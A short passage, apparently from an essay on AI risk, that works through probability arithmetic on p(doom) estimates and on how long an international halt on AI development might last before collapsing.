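$$0.6\times 0.95 + 0.4\times 0.2 = 65\%$$

So a p(doom) above 90% can depend as much on a confident forecast about politics as on one about machines.

Predictions that a halt would last are uncertain too. If an agreement has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it has an 81% chance of surviving two years but only a 35% chance of surviving ten. Nobody knows the actual yearly risk, and it could rise as elections change governments or as cheating gets easier. A government that plans for a ten-year halt should also plan for one that fails in its third year, when companies might resume with better chips and methods than they had when they stopped.
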